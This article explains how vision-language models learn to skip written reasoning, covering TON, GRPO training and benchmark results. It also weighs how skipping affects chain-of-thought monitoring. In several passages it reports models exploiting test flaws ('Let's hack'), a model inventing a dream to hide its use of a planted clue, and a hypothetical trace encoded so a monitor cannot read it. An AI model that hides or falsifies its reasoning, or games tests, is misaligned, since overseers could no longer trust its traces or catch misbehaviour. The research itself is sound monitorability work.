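# How vision-language models learn when to reason, and what skipped reasoning does to transparency

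## What does it mean for a model to skip its reasoning?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Many such models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some have learned to skip that step for some inputs. *Think or Not?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from CLEVR, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes of simple solids, in which a model is asked how many items an image contains. The first image shows a green cylinder, a teal sphere and a golden sphere. The model left the space for its reasoning empty and answered 3. The second image is crowded, and some objects partly hide others. The model wrote a numbered list of the objects, from a small purple rubber sphere to a small green rubber cylinder, checked it for duplicates and answered 8. Another model, which had not learned to skip, wrote a paragraph of reasoning about the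 first image and also answered 3.

A vision-language model turns the picture and the question into a sequence of tokens, small units that stand for patches of the image or fragments of words. It passes the sequence through a stack of layers and produces a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so whatever the model writes becomes input for the next pass. If the model lists eight objects before counting them, the list is still available when it produces the number.

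A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer, between two markers called think tags. The tags let a program separate the trace from the answer so that it can store, hide or check the trace. In Wang and colleagues' example, the model skips its reasoning by writing only a pair of line breaks between the tags. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, applies the term "reasoning model" to any model that outputs such intermediate text, and warns against inferring that it reasons as people do.

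Two kinds of training produce the behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example inputs with complete responses and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. If some of the examples contain empty reasoning blocks, the model learns that format too. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses of its own, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. On the counting task, Wang and colleagues award one point for the right number and one for keeping to the tag format. They run fine-tuning first so that the model can produce the empty block. The model then learns when to use it through reinforcement learning.

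Neither point in that score depends on the trace's content. According to Raschka, the same was true of DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, whose reward depended only on the final answer and the format. Such training doesn't penalize a trace that misdescribes how the model got its answer, provided the answer is right.

### Who decides whether a trace appears

The simplest approach is to let the user decide whether, or how much, the model reasons. Qwen3, an open model family, has a switch that turns thinking on or off, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models offer roughly five or six levels of reasoning effort. Switches are common among open models that handle images. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) compares 21 of these models, and 13 have an official thinking mode.

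A second arrangement uses a router, a separate program that reads the query and sends it either to a reasoning model or to one that answers directly. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), who work on text-only models, object in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* that routers usually need their own labelled data and require developers to maintain several models.

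In the third, the model itself chooses. *VLingNav* (2026) describes a vision-language model for robot navigation that begins each response with one of two special tokens, for thinking on or thinking off, and writes a trace only after the first. Such an opening is a mode token: the first token or tokens of a response, which settle whether a trace follows. Xu and colleagues write the process as two draws from a single set of weights θ:

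m ~ π_θ(m | x), then y ~ P_θ(y | x, m)

Here x is the input, m is the mode and y is the rest of the response. With a switch, the user sets m. With a router, another program does the equivalent by picking the model. Thinking is adaptive in the strict sense only when the model draws m from its own distribution, given x. A model that has both modes in one set of weights is a hybrid model, regardless of what sets m.

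When a user switches thinking off, an empty reasoning block reflects only that setting, whereas under adaptive thinking it reflects how training has led the model to treat that particular input. The method used to suppress a trace can also affect accuracy. For some models in *S1Arena-MM*, accuracy on images and video was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with a thinking prompt followed by a forced empty thought than with thinking simply switched off.

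### Why skip the trace, and why keep it

One reason to skip reasoning is that it makes responses shorter. On CLEVR, Wang and colleagues' smaller model averaged 28 tokens per response after learning to skip, compared with 227 for the version that always reasoned. Accuracy rose from 93.5% to 98.5%, a difference of ten pictures in a test set of 200. Reasoning traces are much longer in *S1Arena-MM*, where models wrote between 331 and 1,286 tokens per video question. In tasks that required repeated actions, they averaged up to 1,973 tokens per decision, and up to 92% of the traces hit the 2,048-token limit.

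Providers charge by the token, so longer reasoning costs more. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) found that thinking accounted for a median of 94.7% of the bill across reasoning runs on text benchmarks. The added delay is less uniform across models. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), a text-based test of looking up financial data, turning reasoning on raised the median response time of OpenAI's model from 9.9 to 31.2 seconds, while the models from Anthropic and Google took only about 1.2 times as long.

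This doesn't make reasoning wasteful in general. In *S1Arena-MM*, thinking raised the accuracy of all 13 switchable models on images, though it worsened the Brier score, a measure of error in the probabilities a model assigns, for ten of them. *Learning When to Think* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that methods that train vision-language models to reason tend to encourage slow thinking on every input, including simple ones.

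The case for keeping the trace is that somebody can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading AI companies and safety organisations, recommends investing in automated monitors that read traces and flag signs of misbehaviour. Sometimes these signs are explicit, as when models exploiting flaws in their tests wrote "Let's hack" in the trace. The paper gives two reasons why monitoring can work. Models need to think out loud to finish some tasks, and they tend to do so on others even when they don't need to.

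A model that stops writing out its reasoning on easy inputs drops text that it tended to write but didn't need, which Korbak and colleagues already regard as an unreliable basis for monitoring. The reasoning it does need to write out remains available, but only if the model keeps writing when the task requires it. Korbak and colleagues also warn that a penalty on length might lead a model to cut important steps. Saving tokens therefore conflicts with monitoring, since a monitor reads the tokens a developer would like to save.

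### No visible reasoning, no reasoning needed, no computation

An empty reasoning block shows only that the model wrote no text between the tags. The claims that the question needed no reasoning and that the model did no work on it each need separate evidence.

A model may have written out its reasoning even when the user sees no separate reasoning trace. *HyperThink* (2026) notes that text-only models in non-thinking mode can still include a step-by-step solution in the answer itself. A company may also have its model write a trace and then withhold or summarise it. For this reason, *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats visibility as a matter of disclosure, which doesn't guarantee that the disclosed text is accurate or complete.

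Whether a question needs written reasoning depends on both the question and the model. *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of this on 1,000 sampled questions with Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a small vision-language model. The model either answered immediately or worked from its own written description instead of the image. It could answer 36.7% of the questions correctly without its reasoning stage, and 32.1% with neither a description nor reasoning. The remaining questions don't necessarily all need reasoning, because the model may fail some of them either way. A model may also reason when it doesn't need to, as in the paragraph about three objects, or leave the reasoning block empty on a question it then gets wrong.

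A model performs computation to produce any answer, even one without written reasoning. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) traced this computation in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an ordinary vision-language model, when it was prompted to reply with only a number. They used 100 pairs of pictures that differed in the number of black dots, for instance three and five. For each pair, they recorded the model's internal states on one picture, ran the model on the other, and replaced selected states with the recorded ones. If the answer changed to the first picture's count, the replaced states carried the count. Up to about layer 15 of 28, the image tokens carried it. Over the next several layers it moved to the last token of the prompt, and the correct number became the top candidate only in layers 27 and 28.

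So the model built up a count without writing any steps, but it did this less well for larger numbers. The internal states for one to four dots formed separate clusters, while those for larger numbers increasingly overlapped. That pattern would fit the opening pair, in which three objects are easy to count and eight are hard, though Che and colleagues did not study a model that had learned to skip its reasoning.

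A model that leaves its reasoning block empty can still do a good deal of computation, but only of limited depth. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical study, treats a model that writes no reasoning chain as a reasoning model whose chain is empty. Such a model has to do everything in one pass through its layers, which is not enough for tasks that require a long series of dependent steps. Adding meaningless filler tokens does not help, because their content is fixed in advance and cannot carry intermediate results forward.

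### Faithfulness and monitorability

When a model does write a trace, the trace's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the answer. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from what the model writes. One such property, from *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), is whether the model is fabricating an answer. Unlike faithfulness, monitorability always depends on the property and the observer.

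The traces in the opening example give some reason to doubt their faithfulness. The one that ends in 8 refers to text entries with three-dimensional coordinates, although the input was a picture and a one-line question. For the same picture, the model that always reasons wrote that it had counted six distinct objects, then listed eleven.

A trace can be monitorable without being faithful. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, an August 2025 study of text questions by the evaluation group METR, gives an example. A model is given a mathematics problem too hard for it, along with a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In its trace, the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The model invented the dream, so the trace is unfaithful about where the answer came from, but an observer can still see that the sum has nothing to do with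 the problem. In METR's experiments, a detector that never saw the clues caught 99.3% of the responses that relied on one and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. METR acknowledges that its prompts pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues unusually often.

Conversely, suppose a model counts eight objects by listing them in a code that its monitor cannot read, and the final number depends on the list. The trace is faithful, but the monitor learns nothing from it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) allow for a similar case when they score text models. A trace can get full marks for containing every necessary step and none for legibility. They do not claim to measure faithfulness, which they think is impossible to measure directly while nobody can fully interpret a model's internal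 computation.

A monitor can also misjudge a trace that it can read. Li and colleagues had text-only models look for security flaws in computer code. In one model, they suppressed an internal signal linked to the step of naming a flaw, and the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is some evidence that the stated step corresponded to something inside the model that affected the answer, though they do not call the traces faithful. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses, given the code, the trace and the reference answer. The jury gave exactly the right grade 42% of the time, while always giving the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time.

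The two properties can also respond differently to the same training. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained text-only models to write shorter traces. As a stand-in for faithfulness, they measured how much a trace helps a second model predict the first model's answers to related questions:

gain = (a_cot − a_no) / (1 − a_no)

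where a_cot is the second model's accuracy with the trace and a_no its accuracy without. For one model, Olmo3-7B, a method that cut the traces by around 70% roughly halved this gain, from 38.4% to about 21%. Monitorability, which they tested by checking whether the trace revealed that a planted suggestion had changed the answer, mostly held up except under very heavy compression. Admitting to such an influence may take only a sentence. The drop in the first measure is harder to interpret than it looks, because in most of the settings where it fell, over half of the loss came from the models answering less consistently. No trace, however honest, could have made those answers predictable.

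Neither definition fits an empty trace well. The trace contains no statement that could be false, and an observer sees only the answer. It would score zero for coverage on Emmons and colleagues' scale, but they apply the scale only to problems hard enough to require written reasoning, which excludes a question about a picture of three objects.

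## Which questions about images need written reasoning?

The case for skipping reasoning assumes that some inputs are easy enough to answer without it. A question can be easy because a person would find it simple, or because models usually get it right, but neither fact settles whether a given model needs a trace for it. That depends on how much more often the model is right when it writes one:

benefit(M, x) = P(correct | M, x, trace) − P(correct | M, x, no trace)

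M is the model, and x is the input, which consists of the image and the question. In terms of accuracy, a trace is worth the tokens it uses when the benefit is clearly above zero. The benefit is zero for any question the model gets wrong with or without a trace, however hard the question is.

Researchers rarely measure how much written reasoning helps on a single input, because that takes many answers with a reasoning trace and many without. More often they collect one answer of each kind per input and sort the inputs into four groups: right both ways, right only with a trace, right only without one, and wrong both ways. The average benefit is the share of inputs that are right only with a trace minus the share that are right only without one.

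### The phone-navigation comparison

Wang and colleagues used a comparison of this kind to motivate TON, their method for training a model to skip reasoning. They used AITZ, a dataset of mobile phone tasks. At each step, the model receives a screenshot, an instruction and a list of earlier actions, and it outputs the next action, such as a click or a scroll. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on examples with reasoning traces and another on examples without. Both copies were right on 52.1% of the items, and only the copy trained without traces was right on a further 14.5%. Their conference slides give figures for the remaining items. Apparently only the copy trained with traces was right on 25.6%, and both copies were wrong on 7.7%.

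If these figures are taken at face value, accuracy is about 78% with traces and 67% without, an average benefit of 11 points. A model might do better by choosing well when to write a trace, since at least one copy was right on 92% of the items.

That last figure, 14.5%, probably overstates how often traces do harm. The two copies have different weights, and even two copies that both learned from traces would disagree on some items. Wang and colleagues don't report how large that ordinary disagreement is, so harm from traces may account for little of the 14.5%. The comparison also doesn't show that a single model with both modes would divide the items in the same way, or that it could predict which group an item belongs to.

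The four shares also conflict with other results in the paper. The copy with traces picked the right type of action 67% of the time and the copy without them 39%, so the copy without traces can't have been right on 52.1% of the items. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 74% and 58%. Under a stricter test that also required details such as where to click, the fine-tuned copies scored 12% and 11%. Traces helped the model choose the type of action but made almost no difference to whether it got the whole action right. The safest conclusion is that a small model can learn to choose a fair number of actions without writing anything first.

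### Seeing, counting and calculating

Studies that cover more tasks find that the effect of reasoning varies widely between them. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prompted 14 ordinary vision-language models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL, either to answer directly or to reason first on 12 kinds of task. Reasoning first raised average performance by 6.1% in mathematics, 4.9% on questions that span several images and 2.9% in science. It lowered performance by 4.8% on counting objects, 4.6% on locating an object from a description and 3.3% on questions that require outside knowledge. The models tested are now old.

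For newer hybrid models, whether thinking helps depends less clearly on whether a question tests perception or reasoning. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) introduces BedBench, a set of tasks about computer-generated objects. Most of these objects consist of 10 to 15 unit blocks, which the model sees from two opposite sides. Across twelve open models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, thinking mode raised accuracy by 13.9 points on counting distinct colours and by 13.8 points on judging whether an object fits in a container, but lowered it on counting the total number of blocks.

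Both the colour task and the block task involve counting, but a model can list colours as it finds them, whereas to count blocks it has to work out how the two views fit together. A larger token budget widened the difference. In two of the strongest models, accuracy on colours rose from 49.0% without thinking to 59.2% with 2,048 tokens, while accuracy on blocks fell from 37.4% to 19.8% with 4,096. The models did poorly in either mode when asked how many blocks there were of each colour. They got every count right 0.7% of the time without thinking and 1.0% with it, compared with 93.3% for people. The thinking prompts also told the models how to break the task down, so the results combine the effect of the mode with that of the prompt.

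Video results follow a similar pattern. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial understanding in streaming video, compares nine models with and without thinking. Thinking raised scores by an average of 3.9 points on questions that required combining several frames, and eight of the nine models improved. On questions about the current view, it lowered scores by 1.0 point, and six of the nine did worse.

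Written reasoning has had only a small benefit on clinical images. In *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) switched thinking on and off in Seed1.5-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two commercial models from that year. The models answered 2,245 questions about radiology images, and named medical concepts and wrote captions for 2,000 images. Thinking made little difference on the questions, and Gemini did slightly worse with it on those that required free-text answers. The gains were a little clearer on concepts and captions, where both models were weaker to begin with.

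Hong and colleagues also asked each model the yes/no questions three times. With thinking on, Gemini's consistency across the three runs fell by 8.8%, and Seed's by 0.84%. A question that seems to need a reasoning trace after one run in each mode may therefore be classified differently if the runs are repeated.

### Why a trace helps with some questions and not others

A reasoning trace is most useful when one step depends on the result of another, which a single pass through the layers handles poorly. In a follow-up experiment on BedBench, Qwen3.5-27B correctly reported the number of blocks of each colour for 68.6% of objects after fine-tuning on 800 examples, up from 3.0%. When asked which colours were most common, it was right 35.0% of the time from the images and 74.2% of the time when given its own counts as text. For objects whose counts were entirely correct, it scored 40.8% from the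 images and 99.4% from the text, so it could easily compare the numbers once they were written down.

Writing cannot help in this way if the numbers are wrong. In a manual check of BedBench traces, 42 of the 44 with wrong answers contained a misreading of the image, and the models often kept reasoning from it. *OVO-S-Bench* likewise attributes 60 to 80% of the wrong traces in three model families to errors about the visual evidence.

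Looking at an image again does not reliably help. When Jin and colleagues covered crucial parts of some images with mosaics, the models expressed more doubt about what they saw but still seldom declined to answer. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) judges that even a model that can reprocess the image while it reasons is unlikely to recover the missing evidence if its perception is inadequate. *Reflect to Inform* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model that returns to the image without guidance on what to look for often just paraphrases itself.

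On BedBench, at least, the missing detail had often reached the part of the model that writes the trace. A probe, a small model that learns to read information out of another model's internal states, recovered the exact colour counts for 65.0% of objects from the image data entering Qwen3.5-27B's language model. Before fine-tuning, the full model answered correctly for 3.0%. The model didn't use the available information, and neither thinking mode nor a larger budget reliably fixed that.

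Long traces may also introduce errors. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse on five perception benchmarks. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, and the reasoning models gave less of this weight to the image, with the share falling further as traces grew longer. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) also reports markedly lower attention to the image when models write a trace than when they don't. In *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026), prompts to think step by step scattered attention away from the image regions relevant to the question, and correct answers tended to come with more attention to those regions.

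Low attention to the image is weak evidence of harm by itself, because a model that has already described the image can reasonably work from its description. A description that doesn't match the image is a more serious problem. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested seventeen models on thirteen datasets and found that prompting them to reason consistently lowered spatial accuracy. It attributes the loss to reasoning that invents visual details based on what usually accompanies similar text.

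When *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared the failures of thinking models with those of ordinary instruction-following models, the thinking models apparently overlooked the image less often but invented more about it. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, visual neglect was much less common in the thinking models (20.0% against 36.6%), but visual hallucination was more common (14.8% against 11.2%). The same pattern held on a second benchmark of university-level questions.

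Liu and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by changing it. They computed the average difference between a model's internal states during long and short traces, then added a multiple of that difference to those states to lengthen or shorten its reasoning. As traces grew, accuracy generally rose and then fell. Mathematical questions benefited from longer traces than did questions about what was in the picture. These results suggest that a moderate amount of reasoning works best and that the right amount depends on the task, but they don't show that reduced attention caused the decline.

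Some of the harm from thinking has nothing to do with neglecting the image. In a text-only test in *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.6-27B whether strings were palindromes. It was right 95.2% of the time without thinking and 88.6% with it. Thinking made essentially no difference on tasks that Gemma 4 31B already handled almost perfectly.

### Difficulty belongs to a model and an input together

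Written reasoning can improve one model's answers to a question and worsen another's. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not To Think*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-VL models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. For each size, they used the same data to train one version to reason before answering and another to answer directly. The table gives each version's accuracy in per cent.

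| Test | 2B, trace | 2B, direct | 7B, trace | 7B, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial perception (CVBench) | 70.4 | 76.8 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Visual puzzles (PuzzleVQA) | 52.5 | 70.9 | 66.6 | 80.7 |
| Charts and other figures (MathVista) | 50.2 | 55.4 | 68.4 | 60.2 |
| Geometry (MathVista) | 37.0 | 38.9 | 60.6 | 55.8 |
| Word problems (MathVista) | 52.2 | 49.5 | 68.3 | 56.5 |

Reasoning lowered the 2B model's score on charts and other figures by 5.2 points and raised the 7B model's by 8.2. On geometry, it also helped the 7B model and hurt the 2B model, though only slightly. Li, Zhong and colleagues found that most of the 2B model's reasoning was trivial and contributed nothing to the answer. The exception was word problems, where reasoning helped the 2B model, probably because they require too much calculation to answer directly. On the puzzles, both models did better when they answered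 directly. Li, Zhong and colleagues suggest that the puzzles depend on visual patterns that are hard to put into words, or that even the 7B model wasn't good enough at them. The training capped answers to the mathematical questions at 512 tokens, so these results provide little evidence about the much longer reasoning traces of current models.

Two models of similar size may differ in which questions they can safely answer without written reasoning, because training matters as well as size. When Li, Zhong and colleagues forced an empty reasoning block on models that had learned to reason, scores on spatial perception and puzzles rose but remained far below those of models that had learned to answer directly, so part of the advantage of direct answering came from training. When Liu and colleagues did the same to other reasoning models, accuracy fell, even on perception.

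Results from 2026 again show that the effect of reasoning depends on model size, though not in every family. In *OVO-S-Bench*, thinking lowered the score of Qwen3.5's 4B version by 1.3 points and raised the 9B version's by 6.7, while scores for Qwen3-VL and InternVL-3.5 barely changed. *You Only Think Once* (2026) tested smaller Qwen3.5 models on six benchmarks of visual mathematics. The 0.8B model averaged 38.3% when it answered directly and 37.3% when it reasoned, partly because many of its traces never ended. With thinking on, the 2B model averaged 60.0% and the 4B model 75.2%. Written reasoning can therefore fail to help the smallest model on a mathematical question because that model can't finish its trace.

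As models improve, some inputs start to need reasoning, because a better model can turn a trace into a correct answer where a weaker one only rambled. Other inputs stop needing it, because the better model can answer correctly without a trace. On BedBench, moving from the 0.8B to the 27B version of Qwen3.5 raised accuracy without thinking by 18 to 42 points on six of the thirteen tasks. One of them was counting distinct colours, which is also where thinking mode helped most. A list of easy questions drawn up for one model is therefore unreliable for its successor. Wang and colleagues cite this dependence on the model as their reason for not deciding in advance which examples should lose their traces.

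## How does a model learn to leave its reasoning out?

If nobody can list in advance which inputs a model can answer without a reasoning trace, the model has to learn this in training. Wang and colleagues presented a method for this, TON (Think-or-Not), at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025. TON first fine-tunes the model on a random mix of responses with and without traces. It then applies GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that scores a model's responses to the same question against one another. The score has no term for brevity, but the trained models write far less.

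### Example traces, half of them removed

Fine-tuning needs example traces, and most datasets don't include any. Wang and colleagues generated them by giving the model, before fine-tuning, the image, the question and the correct answer, and asking for a concise line of thought leading to that answer. They call this reverse thinking, and found it more effective than letting the model attempt each question several times and keeping the traces that ended in the right answer. Reverse thinking produces a trace for every question, including those the model would have got wrong, but the model already has the answer when it writes each one.

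They used reverse thinking for CLEVR and for GeoQA, a set of geometry problems from Chinese middle-school exams. They removed GeoQA's multiple-choice options, so the model had to produce the number itself. AITZ already includes a written reason for each action, and they used these unchanged.

Some of the CLEVR traces may have come from R1-V, the project TON's code builds on. The trace about the crowded picture mentions text entries, which suggests that the model that wrote the example traces worked from a written list of objects. Chen, Li and colleagues distilled R1-V's reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model that would have needed such a list. Wang and colleagues don't mention using those traces, so this is only a guess from the wording.

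The next step is thought dropout. For each training example, a program replaces the reasoning trace with two line breaks with a probability of 50%, leaving the question, tags and answer unchanged. Because the choice is random, nothing in the image or question predicts whether the trace will be missing. The model can learn only that an empty block is acceptable and should appear about half the time. This stage took less than 15 minutes for either size of model.

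### How GRPO turns scores into a preference

In the second stage, the model writes eight responses to each training question on CLEVR and AITZ, and four on GeoQA. On CLEVR and GeoQA, a response earns one point for the correct format and one for the right answer. On AITZ, it earns one point for the format, a second for the right type of action, and a third for a click close enough to the right place. A response with an empty reasoning block still includes the tags, so it earns the format point just as one with a full trace does.

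GRPO then converts each score into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the response did than the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_N)) / std(r_1, …, r_N)

Here r_i is the score of response i, N is the number of responses in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their scores. GRPO uses the group's average as the expected score, while some other reinforcement learning methods train a second network to predict it.

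Training adjusts the model's weights θ to increase this quantity:

J(θ) = mean over i of min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The ratio ρ_i is the probability of response i under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. Raising J makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The clip limits how much one batch of responses can change the model. The last term, which Wang and colleagues weight at β = 0.04, penalizes drift from a reference model, normally the model before reinforcement learning.

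Suppose the model writes eight responses to a counting question. Four contain a trace, and three of those are correct. The other four leave the block empty, and all are correct. All eight follow the format, so the format point cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean. Seven answers are right, which gives a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.331. Each correct response gets an advantage of +0.378, and the wrong one gets −2.646.

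Responses with and without a trace first differ at the mode token, just after the opening think tag. This token is a pair of line breaks if the model skips the trace, and the first word of the trace if it doesn't. Each response's advantage applies to all its tokens, so the advantages at the mode token add up to 3 × 0.378 − 2.646 = −1.512 for thinking and 4 × 0.378 = +1.512 for skipping. The update therefore makes the model more likely to skip the trace on this question, and probably on similar questions too, because the same weights are used for all of them.

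The two totals always cancel, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. A little algebra gives the general case:

S_skip = (n_skip · n_think) / (N · σ) × (a_skip − a_think)

S_skip is the total advantage of the responses that skip, n_skip and n_think are the numbers of responses that skip and think, a_skip and a_think are their average scores, and σ is the group's standard deviation. Only the last bracket can change the sign, and it is a small-sample estimate of the benefit of a trace, as defined earlier, with the sign reversed. GRPO therefore pushes the model towards whichever mode scored better on that question. If all four traces but only one of the empty blocks had been right, as might happen with a crowded picture, the total for skipping would have been −3.10.

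Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare failures more weight. If three of the four empty blocks and two of the four traces had been right, the gap between the modes would still have been 25 points, but the total for skipping would have been 1.03 instead of 1.51. So a question the model nearly always gets right can push it quite hard towards skipping if an occasional trace goes wrong.

### When every response is correct

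When a question is so easy that all eight responses are correct, every score equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is zero. The same happens when all eight responses are wrong.

An easy question of this kind gives the model no reason to prefer the short response, even though skipping is supposed to save tokens on such questions. The advantage formula doesn't measure length, although Wang and colleagues' conference slides describe the group statistics as encouraging short, correct answers when thinking isn't needed. Only the penalty for drifting from the reference model is still active. If that reference is the fine-tuned model, the penalty pulls the skip ratio back towards one half.

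GRPO could favour short answers in a less obvious way. Common implementations divide each response's contribution to the update by its number of tokens, so that long responses don't dominate. The objective printed in the paper has no such division, and the paper doesn't test its effect, so what follows is inference from the formula. The slides show a geometry problem that TON answers in 15 tokens and the always-reasoning model answers in 155. With this division, an advantage of +0.378 would come to 0.025 per token in the short response and 0.0024 in the long one, so the mode token would be reinforced about ten times as strongly in the short correct answer as in the long one.

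A short wrong answer would also get ten times the push, in the opposite direction. If the two modes are equally accurate and responses within each mode have similar lengths, these effects cancel on average. Length normalisation can therefore strengthen a lead that skipping already has, but it can't create one. Where wrong traces are longer than right ones, it would even favour thinking, because it reduces the penalty on the long wrong traces. When all eight responses are correct, the push is zero before normalisation, so dividing it by length changes nothing.

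Yet the skip ratio rose during training on all three benchmarks. The increase must have come largely from questions with mixed results, where two features of training may have favored skipping. First, the model sampled each token at random according to its probabilities, whereas in the tests it always took the most likely one. Random sampling has more chances to go wrong in a long trace. Second, training cut responses off at 2,048 tokens, and a trace that reaches the limit before the answer loses both points. The cutoff therefore penalizes length even though the reward has no term for it. On GeoQA, the 7B model trained to reason every time averaged 1,069 tokens, so some of its traces probably hit the limit.

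Reinforcement learning also improves the direct answers. When a response with an empty reasoning block is correct, the update makes both the empty block and the answer more likely. As direct answers improve, the benefit of a trace shrinks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model gradually internalizes its reasoning. It may simply get better at answering directly through practice, as Li, Zhong and colleagues found with models they trained to give only answers. The preference for skipping can then spread through the shared weights from mixed questions to easy ones, where training does little to counter it. Wang and colleagues didn't run an experiment that would distinguish between these explanations.

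### Why asking for shorter responses failed

Wang and colleagues tried replacing the fine-tuning stage with a prompt. It asked the model to judge whether each question was simple enough to answer directly, described the empty block, and encouraged its use as long as accuracy didn't suffer. They then trained the model with GRPO. Across all its responses in training and testing, the model skipped its reasoning twice on GeoQA and never on AITZ. Its responses were about as long as those of a model whose prompt always asked for reasoning. They attribute this to a habit of long, detailed reasoning from earlier training.

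They also tried rewarding the model for skipping its reasoning. On AITZ, without thought dropout, they added a point for every empty reasoning block. The average extra reward stayed at zero for the first 100 training steps.

GRPO can reinforce only what the model writes during training. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score. If no response in a group contains an empty block, none earns the extra point, so the bonus has no effect on the advantages, however large it is.

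Suppose that before thought dropout, the model leaves the block empty once in a thousand responses. About 0.8% of groups of eight would then contain an empty block. After thought dropout at 50%, if the model skips its reasoning about half the time, 99.2% of groups of eight and 87.5% of groups of four contain both kinds of response. The fine-tuning stage thus lets GRPO compare the two modes on the same question in nearly every group.

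Wang and colleagues met the same obstacle again when they applied GRPO directly to AITZ. The model earned no points for where it clicked because it didn't produce the complicated output format. They had to fine-tune even the always-reasoning model before reinforcement learning could improve it.

These failures occurred in small models that almost never skipped reasoning at first. A hybrid model that already sometimes leaves its reasoning block empty wouldn't face the same obstacle, so a reward for skipping could take effect immediately.

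### How many traces to drop

Wang and colleagues compared dropout rates of 20%, 50% and 80% on AITZ, and the rewards followed similar curves at all three. The skip ratio rose quickly after 20% dropout but stayed fairly stable after 80%. The 20% run is more informative because the model had mostly seen full traces during fine-tuning, so the later rise must have come from reinforcement learning. At 80%, the skip ratio had little room to rise, so a high ratio at the end of that run could largely come from the fine-tuning data.

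A rate of 20% still gives GRPO plenty to compare. If the model skips reasoning a fifth of the time, about 83% of groups of eight will include responses both with and without it. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with a low rate. They also suggest, but didn't test, lowering the rate during training when performance is high and raising it when performance drops.

Wang and colleagues tested whether it helps to choose which reasoning traces to remove. Their slides compare random dropout on GeoQA with a version that takes difficulty into account, apparently judged by the model's accuracy before training. Random dropout reached 51.0% and the difficulty-aware version 50.5%, which is no real difference. This fits the idea that fine-tuning only has to make skipping possible. It would also fit if the model's skipping depended little on difficulty in either case, so it isn't evidence that the model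 learned to skip reasoning on the right questions.

### Accuracy and length

The table compares the original Qwen2.5-VL models, the same models trained with GRPO to reason every time, and TON. Accuracy is given as a percentage. For AITZ, accuracy is the share of steps on which the whole action was right, averaged over four groups of apps. Length is in tokens, per response for CLEVR and GeoQA and per multi-step task for AITZ.

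| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | GRPO accuracy | TON accuracy | GRPO length | TON length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, 3B | 64.0 | 93.5 | 98.5 | 227 | 28 |
| GeoQA, 3B | 36 | 37 | 51 | 272 | 96 |
| GeoQA, 7B | 38 | 44 | 61 | 1,069 | 112 |
| AITZ, 3B | 0 | 59 | 59 | 3,664 | 922 |
| AITZ, 7B | 13 | 23 | 45 | 3,272 | 908 |

The savings range from 65% to 90% across the rows. Shorter responses also made training faster. Reinforcement learning took 57 minutes instead of 1 hour 44 minutes on CLEVR, and 2 hours 34 minutes instead of 3 hours 4 minutes on GeoQA with the 7B model. Both runs are still faster after adding the quarter of an hour for fine-tuning, though this doesn't include the time for generating the example traces.

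When TON wrote a trace on GeoQA, it was about as long as the always-reasoning model's. The average length therefore fell mainly because many responses had no trace, as one would expect if training changed the model's choice of mode token but not the length of its traces.

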